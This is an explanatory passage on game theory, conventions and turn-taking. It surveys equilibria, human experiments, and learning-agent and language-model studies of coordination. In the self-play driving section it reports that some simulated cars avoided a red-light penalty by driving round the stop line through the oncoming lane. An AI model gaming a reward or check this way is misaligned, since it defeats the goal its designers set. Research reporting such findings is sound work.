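The third party can raise the payoff further by having both drivers swerve more often, up to half the time. At that limit, each driver averages 5.25, and a driver told to swerve expects the same payoff from swerving as from going straight. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* gives a general formula for chicken, in which the limit falls as the temptation to go straight against a swerving driver rises. If the payoff for doing so were 10 instead of 7, both could swerve at most a fifth of the time. Each driver would then average 6, compared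 with 3.33 in the mixed equilibrium, but a public coin toss would also give them 6. Private instructions therefore improve most on a public coin toss when the temptation is small.

### Where the signal comes from

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf extended Lewis's account of conventions in the 1990s by treating them as correlated equilibria, which lets a convention depend on events outside the game. Sugden (2019) notes that Vanderschraaf places his later book on justice in the tradition of David Hume, who explained rules of justice by the advantage that all sides get from them. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, describes institutions, such as property, as rules that people use to represent and follow correlated equilibria.

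The economist Herbert Gintis compares a social norm to a choreographer who observes some feature of the world and gives each player a part. "Give way to the right" assigns parts by the drivers' positions, and "meet at the gym on weekdays and the cinema at weekends" assigns them by the day of the week. Lahno finds that this account covers more kinds of rule than one that equates norms with Nash equilibria. It also requires players to know less about one another's reasoning.

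It is hard to explain why all players follow the same signals. Aumann proved in 1987 that rational players will play a correlated equilibrium if they start with the same beliefs about which events and choices are likely to occur together. Duffy and Feltovich's *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010) reports that the economist Faruk Gul objected that shared starting beliefs are hard to justify without describing an earlier stage at which players acquired them. Gintis concedes that the theory does not explain why players would have such beliefs or choose one equilibrium over another. Lahno concludes that the theory needs to be supplemented by sociology or psychology, because rational players have a reason to follow a norm only if they already expect others to do so.

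A government can create these expectations by installing a light and announcing what the colours mean, while precedent and analogy can establish a first-come rule. *The fitness landscape of social norms* describes a proposal by the biologists Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay, in which people compare how well different ways of reading a signal have worked and adopt the more successful ones. This could explain how a population learns to use an existing signal, but not why a signal with suitable odds exists. Every junction has a left and a right, but none has a built-in device that draws instructions at set odds and shows each driver only their own. The theory is therefore more convincing for norms that use public facts than for those that would need carefully balanced private information.

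### Do people follow recommendations?

Experimenters can supply the signals that tell players who should yield. Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, had people play a hawk-dove game in which two hawks got 3 each, two doves got 39 each, and a hawk who met a dove got 48 while the dove got 9. A computer privately recommended an action to each player. It recommended each of the two hawk-dove outcomes 37.5 per cent of the time, and dove to both players the other 25 per cent. If everyone followed the recommendations, players would average about 31, compared with 21 in the mixed equilibrium.

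People followed roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations in the main version, but were reluctant to follow some of them. The scheme worked when they played against robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings, so a dislike of unequal payoffs was not the obstacle. Cason and Sharma attribute the reluctance to players' uncertainty about what others would do. A player told to be a dove could expect 21 whether or not they obeyed, so even a slight suspicion that the other player might ignore a recommendation to be a hawk made disobeying the better choice.

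Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people follow any correlated equilibrium or only those with high payoffs. In their experiment, 192 people played chicken for 40 rounds, 20 of them with recommendations. Each player got 7 if both yielded and 0 if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Each session used one of four sets of odds for the recommendations, and the experimenters announced the odds to everyone. The "good", "Nash" and "bad" sets were all correlated equilibria. The "very good" set was not, because both players were told to yield so often that a player told to yield would gain by ignoring the recommendation.

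| Recommendations | Both yield | One goes | Both go | Average if all obeyed | Obeyed "go" | Obeyed "yield" | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 33% | 67% | 0% | 6.33 | 73.5% | 73.2% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.00 | 56.7% | 77.7% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.80 | 47.7% | 63.1% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 80% | 20% | 0% | 6.80 | 51.1% | 60.8% | 5.35 |

Players who ignored the recommendations and used the mixed equilibrium would have matched a "go" recommendation 40 per cent of the time and a "yield" recommendation 60 per cent. The good and Nash recommendations clearly influenced people, but the others had much less effect. By the last five rounds, people followed 76 per cent of the good recommendations and only 51 per cent of the very good ones. They seem to obey a signal when obeying is in their own interest and the whole scheme pays more than they could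 get without it, as is the case with an ordinary traffic light.

The bad recommendations are a problem for the claim that norms are simply correlated equilibria. Each player's best reply was to obey if the others did, yet players mostly disobeyed and earned more than they would have by obeying. Even the successful recommendations raised earnings little. Players averaged 5.39 without any recommendations, and the differences in average payoff between the four sets of odds were not statistically significant. Players ignored about a quarter of the good recommendations, and one disobedient player is enough to cause a crash.

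### Roles that make groups unequal

A rule based on position treats drivers alike in the long run, because everyone is on the right about half the time, but a rule based on group membership favours one group. Suppose half the drivers have red cars, half have blue ones, and the convention is that red goes first. When a red car meets a blue one, the red driver gets 3 and the blue driver 2. When two cars of the same colour meet, the rule doesn't settle who yields, and the drivers average 0.4 in the mixed equilibrium. Red drivers therefore average 1.7 and blue drivers 1.2, whereas everyone would average 2.5 under a rule based on position. Blue drivers still cannot gain by refusing to yield to red ones, since they would crash.

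O'Connor argues in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) that gender, race and other social categories can work this way. People learn to treat members of each category differently, and one group can end up with the better role even if nobody is prejudiced and the groups are equally able. Which group benefits may depend on chance, but a difference in size or a small difference in power can favour one group. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of a population that mixes at random, its members meet the majority in nine out of ten encounters, while members of the majority meet the minority in one out of ten. The minority can therefore learn to give way before the majority does.

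Whether such a convention leaves the disadvantaged group worse off than having no convention depends on the payoffs. In the notation used earlier for symmetric games, someone who always yields to a person who always goes gets *c*. This exceeds the payoff in the mixed equilibrium by

(*c* − *a*)(*c* − *d*) / (*b* + *c* − *a* − *d*)

In any anti-coordination game, the denominator and *c* − *a* are both positive, so the sign depends on whether *c* is larger than *d*. At the crossroads, *c* is larger, so the blue drivers, who always yield, get 2 instead of the 0.4 they would get without the rule, though they are still worse off than the red drivers. In chicken and most hawk-dove games, *d* is larger, and the group that always yields would do better without the roles. The preference between *c* and *d*, which Lewis used to distinguish conventions with common interests from those with conflict,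 therefore also determines whether an unfair convention leaves the disadvantaged group better off than no convention would.

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested whether groups will divide into unequal roles. They used the payoffs of 15, 9, 3 and 0 from the possession example. Eight sets of 10 or 12 students played in two-minute periods, changing their actions as often as they liked and seeing the results at once. In half the periods, each person's payoff depended on everyone else's choices. In the other half, the software split the room into two groups, and each person's payoff depended only on the other group's choices. The players did not know which arrangement applied or which group they were in.

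With one population, the share of hawks reached the predicted two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two, it also rose quickly at first, but then the groups moved apart. By the end of a period, the share of hawks was about 60 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. With one population, the gap was 23 points, about what chance alone would produce. Earnings rose from 55 per cent of the maximum to 77 per cent, and inequality also rose. The division was incomplete: on average, one player in the hawkish group still played dove, and one or two in the dovish group still played hawk.

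The groups' history affected which one became the hawks, as it does for driving on the left or right. The experimenters gave everyone a random action at the start of each period, which sometimes put the share of hawks above two thirds in one group and below it in the other. If the group above two thirds had been the hawks before, it became the hawks again about 90 per cent of the time. If the other group had been the hawks before, each group was about equally likely to become the hawks.

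This result supports the part of O'Connor's argument about learning. The players accepted an outcome that paid one side 15 and the other 3, although nobody had assigned the roles. But because they did not know about the groups, they could not have resented the inequality as a group or organized against it. The experiment also does not show that people would choose to use a visible label.

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, did use visible labels. In 24 of their 32 sessions, which involved 640 people in all, players drew a red or blue card from a shuffled pack and saw their opponent's colour in every round. They then played a hawk-dove game in which two hawks lost 2 each, two doves got 1 each, and a hawk who met a dove got 2 while the dove got nothing. The software told every player that they were choosing rows of the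 payoff table. In separate sessions with a battle-of-the-sexes game, the difference between choosing rows and choosing columns had itself become a convention that favoured the row players.

Sixteen of the sessions with colours began with 32 rounds of this game. In 15 of them, one colour became dominant, on average about halfway through. Blue became dominant in nine sessions and red in six, as one would expect if the choice was more or less arbitrary. Over all 32 rounds, players of the dominant colour chose hawk in 62 per cent of their meetings with the other colour, while players of the other colour did so in 26 per cent. Both players chose hawk in 14 per cent of these meetings, compared with about 29 per cent of meetings between players of the same colour, who could not use colour to settle who should yield.

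The frequencies of the outcomes imply that in meetings between colours, the favoured players earned about 94 Australian cents a round and the others 22. (The paper's summary table gives 66 cents for the favoured players, which does not fit its other figures.) Averaged over all meetings, even the disadvantaged players earned about 21 cents, more than the 13 cents that people earned in sessions without colours. People without colours earned so little because they chose hawk about half the time, instead of the predicted third, and often fought. In theory, they should have earned more than the disadvantaged players, because *d* is larger than *c* in this game. The 21 cents also include early rounds, before the convention had formed. Once it holds completely, disadvantaged players earn nothing in meetings with the other colour.

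The same people then played 32 rounds of a second game, which added a cooperative option. Two players who both chose it got 3 each, but a hawk who met a cooperator got 4 and the cooperator got −1. In the last 11 rounds of sessions with an established convention, one player chose hawk and the other dove in 81 per cent of meetings between the two colours. When two disadvantaged players met, both cooperated 90 per cent of the time. Two favoured players both cooperated only 4 per cent of the time, and both chose hawk about half the time. As a result, the disadvantaged players almost caught up, earning 70.5 cents a round over the whole second game compared with 77 for the favoured players.

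Only one of the eight sessions that began with the second game developed a colour convention while the cooperative option was available, but four did after moving on to the simpler game. Labels therefore produced inequality most reliably where players could avoid a fight only if one of them gave way. The colours always divided the players into equal halves, so the experiment could not test O'Connor's claim about minorities.

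## Taking turns

Two people who meet repeatedly can share the better role without a label to tell them apart. Suppose two neighbours reach the same crossroads every morning and go first on alternate days. Each gets 3 one day and 2 the next, the same average of 2.5 as under the rule about position. A neighbour who went when it was their turn to yield would crash and get −10, and one who waited when it was their turn to go would get 0. Each morning's outcome is therefore an equilibrium by itself. The neighbours need no threat of punishment, and neither has a reason to cheat even on the last morning before one of them moves away.

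Turn-taking also suits the diners, one of whom prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. If they eat together every week and alternate between the restaurants, each gets an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 0.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

In some games a pair can do better than by taking turns. In chicken with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1, taking turns gives each driver an average of 3.5, while both swerving every time would give each of them 4. Taking turns is better only if the two players' payoffs when one gives way add up to more than twice what each gets when both do. *How individuals learn to take turns* conjectures that people who repeat a game often enough will tend to alternate when this condition holds and to act alike when it doesn't.

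### When turns depend on the future

When players in a prisoner's dilemma take turns defecting, the one whose turn it is to cooperate has a reason to defect too. *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) gives an example in which two players get 2.3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets −1. Taking turns to defect averages 2.5 per round, but the player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up 3 by accepting −1 instead of 2. In the next round, that player gets 6 if the turns continue and only 2 if they break down. Giving up 3 now for 4 later is worthwhile only if a payoff in the next round counts for more than three quarters of the same payoff today. Economists call the relative weight of the later payoff the discount factor. It can represent impatience or the chance that the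 pair will not meet again.

In the earlier notation for symmetric games, with A for the tougher action, Lau and Mui show that turn-taking is an equilibrium at any discount factor if *a* < *c*, as at the crossroads. If *a* > *c*, the discount factor must exceed (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *a*). In this second case, turn-taking also fails if the players know which round is the last. Nobody will accept a bad turn in that round, so nobody has a reason to accept one in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

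A small change in payoffs can move a real situation from one case to the other. Lau and Mui describe two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a poor one, and split the catch if they choose the same spot. If the spots are worth 3 and 2, sharing the good one gives each man 1.5, which is less than the 2 he would get alone at the poor one. If the good spot is worth 5, sharing it gives him 2.5, and he does best to go there whatever the other does. Taking turns would still give each of them 3.5 on average, but the arrangement now depends on both men expecting to fish together again. Fishermen in Turkey rotate fishing spots, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines rotate the use of irrigation water.

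### Who goes first

Neighbours meeting at the crossroads for the first time have not yet established whose turn it is to go. In Lau and Mui's strategy, each goes with a fixed probability until one goes and the other yields. From then on, each does what the other did last time, so they swap roles every round. If either breaks the pattern, both return to choosing at random.

If each player goes with probability *q*, they make different choices with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so they need 1/(2*q*(1 − *q*)) rounds on average, counting the one in which they succeed. At the crossroads, the fastest way to separate is not the cheapest:

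| Each driver's chance of going | Rounds needed | Rounds in which both crash | Rounds in which both wait | Average loss per driver, compared with taking turns from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 1.16 | 5.6 |
| 1/5 | 3.1 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 6.6 |

The middle row applies Lau and Mui's equations to the crossroads with a discount factor of 0.9. Drivers who will meet again go more often than the one time in five of the single game, because if both go or both wait, they also delay taking turns. This delay raises the loss when both wait from 3 to about 7, and the loss when they crash from 12 to about 17, so the two losses become closer in proportion. Including the rounds before they start taking turns, each driver's payoffs are worth the same as receiving 2.0 every round.

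Once one driver has gone and the other has yielded, both remember who went, and this shared history gives them different roles that they didn't have when they first met at the junction. In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, players even choose early actions that cannot be their best in that round, in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

Haller and Crawford's players have identical preferences, so they don't mind which precedent they set, but the neighbours do, because they could use the same memory to follow either of two rules. "Whoever went last time yields" produces turns, while "whoever went last time goes again" gives one of them 3 every day and the other 2. Both rules are equilibria, but the first meeting matters much more under the second. At a discount factor of 0.9, going first is worth 10 more than yielding first if the roles are permanent, and only about 0.5 more if they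 alternate. With permanent roles, each neighbour would go with probability one half until one went and the other yielded, and the chance of a crash on the first morning would be 25 per cent instead of 9. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) similarly divides the benefit of turn-taking into less conflict and better coordination.

A wider gap between the good role and the bad one usually prolongs the struggle over who goes first, but Lau and Mui found exceptions in games where a clash is so bad that players go less than half the time. In these games, a wider gap can make players go more often, which brings them closer to one half, the rate at which they separate fastest, with one going and the other yielding. At the crossroads, if the driver who goes got 4 and the one who yields got 1, each would go 32 per cent of the time instead of 30, and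 they would separate slightly sooner.

### Learning to alternate

People can take a long time to discover turn-taking. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, 24 pairs chose between a freeway and a side road 300 times. If both took the freeway, they got nothing. If only one did, that player got 300 points and the other lost 100. If both took the side road, each lost 200. The freeway was the better choice whatever the other player did, which makes the game closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to the crossroads. Taking turns would earn each player an average of 100 points a round.

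Seventeen pairs eventually settled into lasting alternation. One typical pair took more than 200 rounds to do so. By Lau and Mui's formula, the players needed to value the next round only a third as much as the present one, so impatience probably doesn't explain the delay. Most people seem to have found the pattern by accident. Both players had to change routes in the same round and in opposite directions, and some hardly ever changed. If the two players change routes in shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of rounds, they will swap by chance about once every 2/(*r*₁*r*₂) rounds. This is once every 8 rounds if each changes half the time, and once every 200 if each changes a tenth of the time.

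For four people who each change routes one time in ten, the corresponding wait is about 27,000 rounds, and groups of four beginners rarely learned to alternate within 300 rounds. But two pairs that had already learned to take turns coordinated quickly when they formed a group of four. The instructions also helped. People whose instructions hinted that "variable, situation-dependent decisions" could earn everyone 100 points a round changed routes 75 per cent more often than people in control experiments.

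### Turns or private cutoffs

Taking turns doesn't account for how much each person wants the better role on a particular occasion. In *Which Way to Cooperate*, Kaplan and Ruffle (2011) tested when people prefer a rule that does. In each of 80 rounds with the same partner, players privately received a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to enter or stay out. A player who stayed out earned nothing, and one who entered alone earned their number. If both entered, each earned a third of their own number. Each player always earned more by entering, but the pair could earn more if only one entered.

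A pair could earn an average of 3 a round between them by taking turns, and almost as much, 2.88, by using a cutoff rule in which each person entered only with a 3, 4 or 5. The cutoff rule best described the play of about 62 per cent of the 62 people who learned their partner's number after each round, and only one pair in this group took turns. Among another 62 people, who never learned their partner's numbers, the rule best described 39 per cent, and two pairs took turns.

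Kaplan and Ruffle then added 100 to every number, so that players received between 101 and 105. Turn-taking now best described the play of 73 per cent of the 60 people who saw their partner's numbers afterwards and 64 per cent of the 70 who did not. Almost nobody used the best cutoff. When numbers vary a lot, a player who uses a cutoff gives up only the rounds that are worth least, and can start without waiting for their partner to join in. When every round is worth about the same, a player loses nearly as much by staying out on a low number as on a high one, and taking turns ensures that exactly one player enters.

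The paper's example is taxi drivers, who take fares in order of arrival at a taxi stand, where every driver is equally close to the passengers. When a passenger telephones, the drivers who are nearby and free respond.

A private cutoff would be risky at the crossroads, because if drivers went only when they were in a hurry, any two hurried drivers who met would crash. Kaplan and Ruffle prove that if all the numbers are equally likely, taking turns is the better rule when entering together leaves both players with almost nothing.

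The last rounds of this experiment show how much turn-taking depended on players expecting more rounds. Players who saw numbers from 101 to 105, and learned their partner's afterwards, stayed out about 40 per cent of the time for most of the game. This fell to 23 per cent in the second-to-last round and 5 per cent in the last. Drivers at the crossroads would not have this reason to stop taking turns, because they have no known last round.

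### Seeing the other player move

In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) used a game closer to the crossroads, in which yielding is the best reply to a partner who doesn't. They recruited 568 people online and paired them for 50 or 60 rounds. Each partner moved a marker towards one of two targets, one worth 1 cent and the other 2 or 4 cents. If they went to the same target, neither earned anything. The better target appeared at the top or bottom at random, so a pair could share it fairly by taking turns, or by one person always going to the top and the other to the bottom. Some pairs had to choose a target before setting off, while others could watch each other and change course.

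| | Rounds without a clash | Fairness | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose in advance, 2-cent prize | about 70% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Chose in advance, 4-cent prize | about 70% | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Could change course, 2-cent prize | 84% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Could change course, 4-cent prize | 84% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Fairness is the number of times the less successful partner won the larger prize, divided by the number of times the more successful partner did. Unpredictability measures how hard it is to predict a round's outcome from the previous round's, so a pair with a firm convention scores low.

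Pairs who chose in advance avoided clashes much more often than players in the mixed equilibrium, who would do so in 44 per cent of rounds with a 2-cent prize and 32 per cent with a 4-cent prize. Pairs who could change course avoided even more clashes, but they formed firm conventions only with the 4-cent prize. With 2 cents at stake, they could sort things out each round, as pedestrians do. With 4 cents, they held out longer in the early rounds, then settled into a regular pattern and had less conflict than the 2-cent pairs for the rest of the game. Raising the prize made clashes more costly and the two roles more unequal, so the experiment cannot show which change encouraged people to form a convention.

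### Language models that would not alternate

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the battle of the sexes against a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one that gave GPT-4 the higher payoff. GPT-4 kept choosing that option and so matched the program only half the time. With the restaurant payoffs, a player who did this would average 1, while one who followed the program would average 1.5. Changing the names and order of the options made no difference, and when the researchers swapped the payoffs, GPT-4 kept choosing the new higher-payoff option.

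GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move as well as choose its own, it predicted correctly from round 5. When they asked it to predict as an outside observer of the same game, it was correct from round 3. It alternated from round 6, but only when they asked it to predict before choosing. The researchers had otherwise limited GPT-4 to a single-token answer, with no room to reason first, so the failure may be due as much to the format as to the model. Akata and colleagues added human players in the version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025, and again found that language models did well in games that reward self-interest but less well in those that require coordination.

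Later tests found large differences between models. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes, GPT-4o did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These results measure matching rather than turn-taking, since two agents who always chose the same player's favourite would match as often as two who alternated. Letting agents talk does not reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without communication when they played in English or Arabic. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

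### Turns among strangers

A driver who meets someone different every morning cannot take turns in the same way. Having yielded yesterday, she can't expect today's driver to yield in return, because he doesn't know about it. If everyone in a town went at one crossing and yielded at the next, two drivers who met would do no better than if each had tossed a coin, which gives an average payoff of −1.25.

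Even two people who meet regularly must agree on whose turn it is. If two neighbours switch actions every morning and one of them miscounts, they will crash one day and both wait the next, averaging −5 until one of them breaks the pattern. Lau and Mui's strategy avoids this by having both players choose at random again after any mistake.

People can carry the habit of taking turns from one partner to another. In *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) had people play a series of repeated games, each with a new partner. According to Kaplan and Ruffle, who cite an earlier version of the study, experience of taking turns in one game was linked to successful turn-taking in the next. But each new pair still had to work out who would go first.

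Strangers can take turns if they can all see something that tracks the turns. A rule could give north-south traffic priority in even-numbered minutes and east-west traffic priority in odd ones. A traffic light works in much the same way and also shows whose turn it is. Where two lanes merge one car at a time, drivers can see who has just gone. Otherwise, strangers can rely on a visible role, such as position, which doesn't require them to remember earlier meetings.

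### Conversation

People also take turns when they talk. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described how speakers decide who goes next. The current speaker can choose someone, for example by asking them a question. Otherwise the first person to start gets the turn, and if nobody starts, the current speaker may continue. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about a fifth of a second.

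Conversation resembles the crossroads because people usually do best if one speaks while the other listens. But overlapping speech is rarely a disaster, and people can repair it within a second or so. The role a person prefers also varies, since someone may be eager to tell a story but reluctant to answer a question. The rules that Sacks and colleagues describe rely less on remembering who spoke last than on signals from the current speaker and on who starts first. In a group of three or more, two people may exchange many turns while a third says nothing. Two people alternate turns almost by definition, because one person's turn ends when the other's begins, but one of them may still do nearly all the talking.

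## What learning agents do in the two games

A simulated driver can learn a convention without reasoning about what others expect. It tries actions, records their payoffs and comes to favour whichever has worked best. Computer scientists have used such programs since the 1990s to study whether a population settles on one norm, and how long that takes.

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied one of the simplest learning rules in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions* (1997). Under their "highest cumulative reward" rule, an agent adds up what each action earned in its last few meetings and picks the action with the larger total. For example, a driver who remembers four meetings on the left that earned −2 in total and two on the right that earned 2 in total will keep right next time. Yang and colleagues report that the rule produced conventions efficiently in a class of games.

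### The social-learning model

In 2007 Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, introduced a model in which each agent learns from meetings with many partners instead of playing the same one repeatedly. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, describe how it applies to both road games. Each round has five steps:

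1. The simulation pairs each agent with a partner, drawn at random from the population or from the agent's neighbours.
2. It gives one of them the rows of the payoff table and the other the columns. At a crossroads, these roles stand for having the other car on one's left or on one's right.
3. Each agent chooses an action, usually the one that has worked best for it in that role, but occasionally one at random.
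4. Each receives a payoff.
5. Each updates what it has learned about that action in that role.

Q-learning, a common way to update, keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. In its simplest form, with a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the latest payoff. Suppose a driver at the crossroads starts with an estimate of 0 for going. A crash, worth −10, lowers the estimate to −1. Three successful crossings, worth 3 each, then raise it to −0.6, −0.24 and 0.08.

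Agents in this model cannot recognise one another, so they can only learn how to act in a given role, whoever they meet. A norm has emerged when nearly all agents have learned compatible rules.

Mukherjee and colleagues simulated only the choice of side. They placed 225 agents on a square grid and gave them 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. They counted a norm as established when the average payoff reached 3.5, which meant that 90 per cent of meetings ended in a match. Q-learners that chose at random a tenth of the time could hardly exceed that rate. The populations settled on the left about as often as on the right.

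Speed depended greatly on the learning rule. Q-learners needed about 100 rounds. Agents that adjusted the probabilities of their actions, slowly when doing well and quickly when doing badly, needed about 1,000. Agents that counted what others had done and chose the best reply needed about 50,000.

### What the row and column labels add

Yang and colleagues' rule for an intersection, "yield to the left", depends on agents learning separately for each role. When they do, swapping the names of the column players' actions turns one of the two games into the other. A learning rule that treats both actions alike will therefore take the same time on average in either game and succeed equally often.

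Without the labels, agents choosing a side of the road would learn faster, because they would use every meeting to learn one choice instead of two. Agents at the intersection could not succeed in more than half their meetings, the limit for identical players, however long they practised.

The crossroads payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −10 would slow learning even with labels. If half the drivers in each role go at first, going earns −3.5 on average and yielding earns 1, so drivers in both roles learn to yield. Going earns more than yielding only once fewer than one in five drivers go. Drivers in the role where yielding has become more common then end up yielding, while drivers in the other role learn to go. On the two-way road, by contrast, any chance imbalance starts to grow at once. Oprea and colleagues saw similar stages in two groups of people, which first moved in the same direction and then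 diverged.

Later researchers relaxed several of the model's assumptions. Yang and colleagues studied games with many actions, where ordinary learners converge slowly or not at all. They divided the agents into groups, each with a supervisor that collected its members' experiences and sent back rules and suggestions. Norms emerged faster than in earlier models, but the agents no longer learned only from their own meetings.

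Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards*, object that earlier models describe an agent's situation only by its role and count every outcome as a success or a failure. In their model, a car waits to turn left from a side road onto a main road in Britain. Its situation includes its role, its distance from an approaching car and both cars' speeds, so a driver can learn to yield when the gap is small and go when it is large. The original model cannot represent this rule. Rewards can be high, medium or low, so a population may settle on a norm that works but is not the best available.

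### Learning on a simulated road

In *Emergence of Norms for Social Efficiency in Partially Iterative Non-Coordinated Games*, Sugawara (2011) had 40 agents drive cars round a two-lane ring road, 20 in each direction, with four narrow places where only one car could pass. Two cars that met at a narrow place could each proceed or stay, and if neither got through, they had to choose again. A car that proceeded earned 3 if the other stayed and −5 if both proceeded. Sugawara varied the payoffs for staying to create five types of driver, and gave every driver in a population the same type.

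| Type of driver | Payoff for staying while the other proceeds | Payoff if both stay | Order of payoffs | Did trips become faster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0 | Crossroads | Yes |
| Normal | −0.5 | 0 | Chicken | Yes |
| Selfish | −0.5 | −0.5 | Between the two | Yes |
| Generous | 3 | −0.5 | Both roles equally good | Yes |
| Self-centred | −5 | −0.5 | Proceeding is never worse | No |

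The results fit the test for anti-coordination. The first four types do better by staying when the other car proceeds, and all of them learned to get round the ring faster. Selfishness alone did not prevent a norm from forming, but self-centred drivers dislike giving way as much as they dislike a deadlock, so they have no reason to learn to stay.

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) simulates an intersection that each car crosses only once. Cars pass on what they have learned to new arrivals travelling in the same direction, so experience builds up even though the cars keep changing. When traffic was equal in all directions, north-south cars learned to go and east-west cars learned to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs, and the reverse norm arose in the other 492. A fair coin would often give a split at least that uneven, so neither direction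 seems to have had an advantage.

When north-south traffic was 30 per cent heavier, north-south cars gained priority. The researchers then made traffic heavier on the east-west road, and priority passed to east-west cars. The first norm took about 25,000 time steps to form, and its replacement took about 6,000. A pure convention would have survived the change, since no driver gains by breaking it alone. But in this simulation traffic can alter the payoffs, because the penalty for stopping grows the longer a car has waited. After six steps, stopping is as bad as crashing, so a driver can do no worse by going. Queues on the busier road probably increased the penalty for stopping there.

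Since a car's direction never changes, this norm always favours the same drivers, unlike a norm based on left and right. Mashayekhi and colleagues therefore added a form of guilt, which led cars with priority to give way to cars that had waited much longer. The number of cars with the longest delay, six steps, fell from 650 to 425. Average travel time was about 19 per cent shorter than with traffic lights that responded to arriving cars. But the drivers had to crash many times before they learned the norm, so real traffic could not learn it the same way.

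In these simulations the researchers chose the actions in advance. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) instead trained simulated cars to control their own speed and, in some experiments, their path. Cars earned a reward for reaching their destination, an equal penalty for colliding or leaving the road, and smaller penalties for slow or jerky driving. No reward depended on obeying traffic lights or keeping to one side. The cars still learned to stop at lights and use lanes, and cars trained in groups of eight crossed an intersection in two lanes on the right-hand side.

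Crowding and poor visibility encouraged these rules. A car alone at an intersection had no need to obey the lights, and cars trained in heavier traffic disobeyed them less often. The researchers also randomly blocked some of each car's distance-sensor readings. Cars that lost a quarter or half of their readings followed lanes more consistently than cars with perfect vision, though cars that lost three quarters learned poorly. A driver that cannot see others clearly has to rely on what they usually do, rather than work out each encounter separately.

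The lights had no built-in meaning. Each car received a number for the state of the light, and the researchers had to watch the trained cars to find out which number had come to mean "stop". The cars thus solved the coordination problem of what the signal meant as well as the problem of who should yield.

### Self-play on a city map

More recent projects train driving programs on far more experience through self-play, where a program learns by interacting with copies of itself. In one test, Gigaflow (2025) drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used a similar method on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. Its main test of traffic rules used a program with the equivalent of 57 years of driving experience.

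The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road marked with a yield line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. None collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of cases. When the researchers hid the line from both cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The program had learned to avoid collisions by having one car yield, but it had not learned to use the role that tells human drivers which car should do so. The researchers did not identify what it used instead. Two copies of the same program can rely on any difference that both can detect, such as a slight one in position or speed.

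The program also had no reward for stopping at the line, so its indifference is unsurprising. Even when it lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, some cars drove round the line through the oncoming lane, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction.

Avoiding a crash depends on both drivers. Sisask and colleagues trained cars with randomly varied penalties for collisions, and about one car in ten had a very low penalty. Once one driver was careless, the other's caution made little difference, and pairs with at least one low-penalty car made up roughly 19 per cent of all pairs but 49 per cent of collisions.

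### When people have one choice for all their neighbours

In the social-learning model, an agent can go at one meeting and yield at the next. Anti-coordination is harder when people must use the same action with everyone they know. People in a network of any shape can still all match by choosing the same action. But with only two actions, some neighbours must match in any ring with an odd number of people, such as the earlier triangle. If people alternate round the ring, the last person ends up with the same action as the first.

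A group where everyone knows everyone does best by splitting as evenly as possible between the two actions. With four people, 4 of the 6 pairs then choose different actions, and with ten people, 25 of the 45 pairs do. The proportion of such pairs falls towards one half as the group grows. A rule based on roles avoids this limit. For example, three drivers who meet two at a time can all yield to the car on the left, because each will sometimes be the one who goes.

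People can reach a reasonable arrangement through simple adjustments if they adjust one at a time. Suppose each person switches whenever more than half of their neighbours take the same action as they do. Every switch reduces the number of pairs that clash, so the switching eventually stops. At that point everyone differs from at least half of their neighbours. If everyone switches at once, however, three people who start with the same action will switch back and forth together indefinitely.

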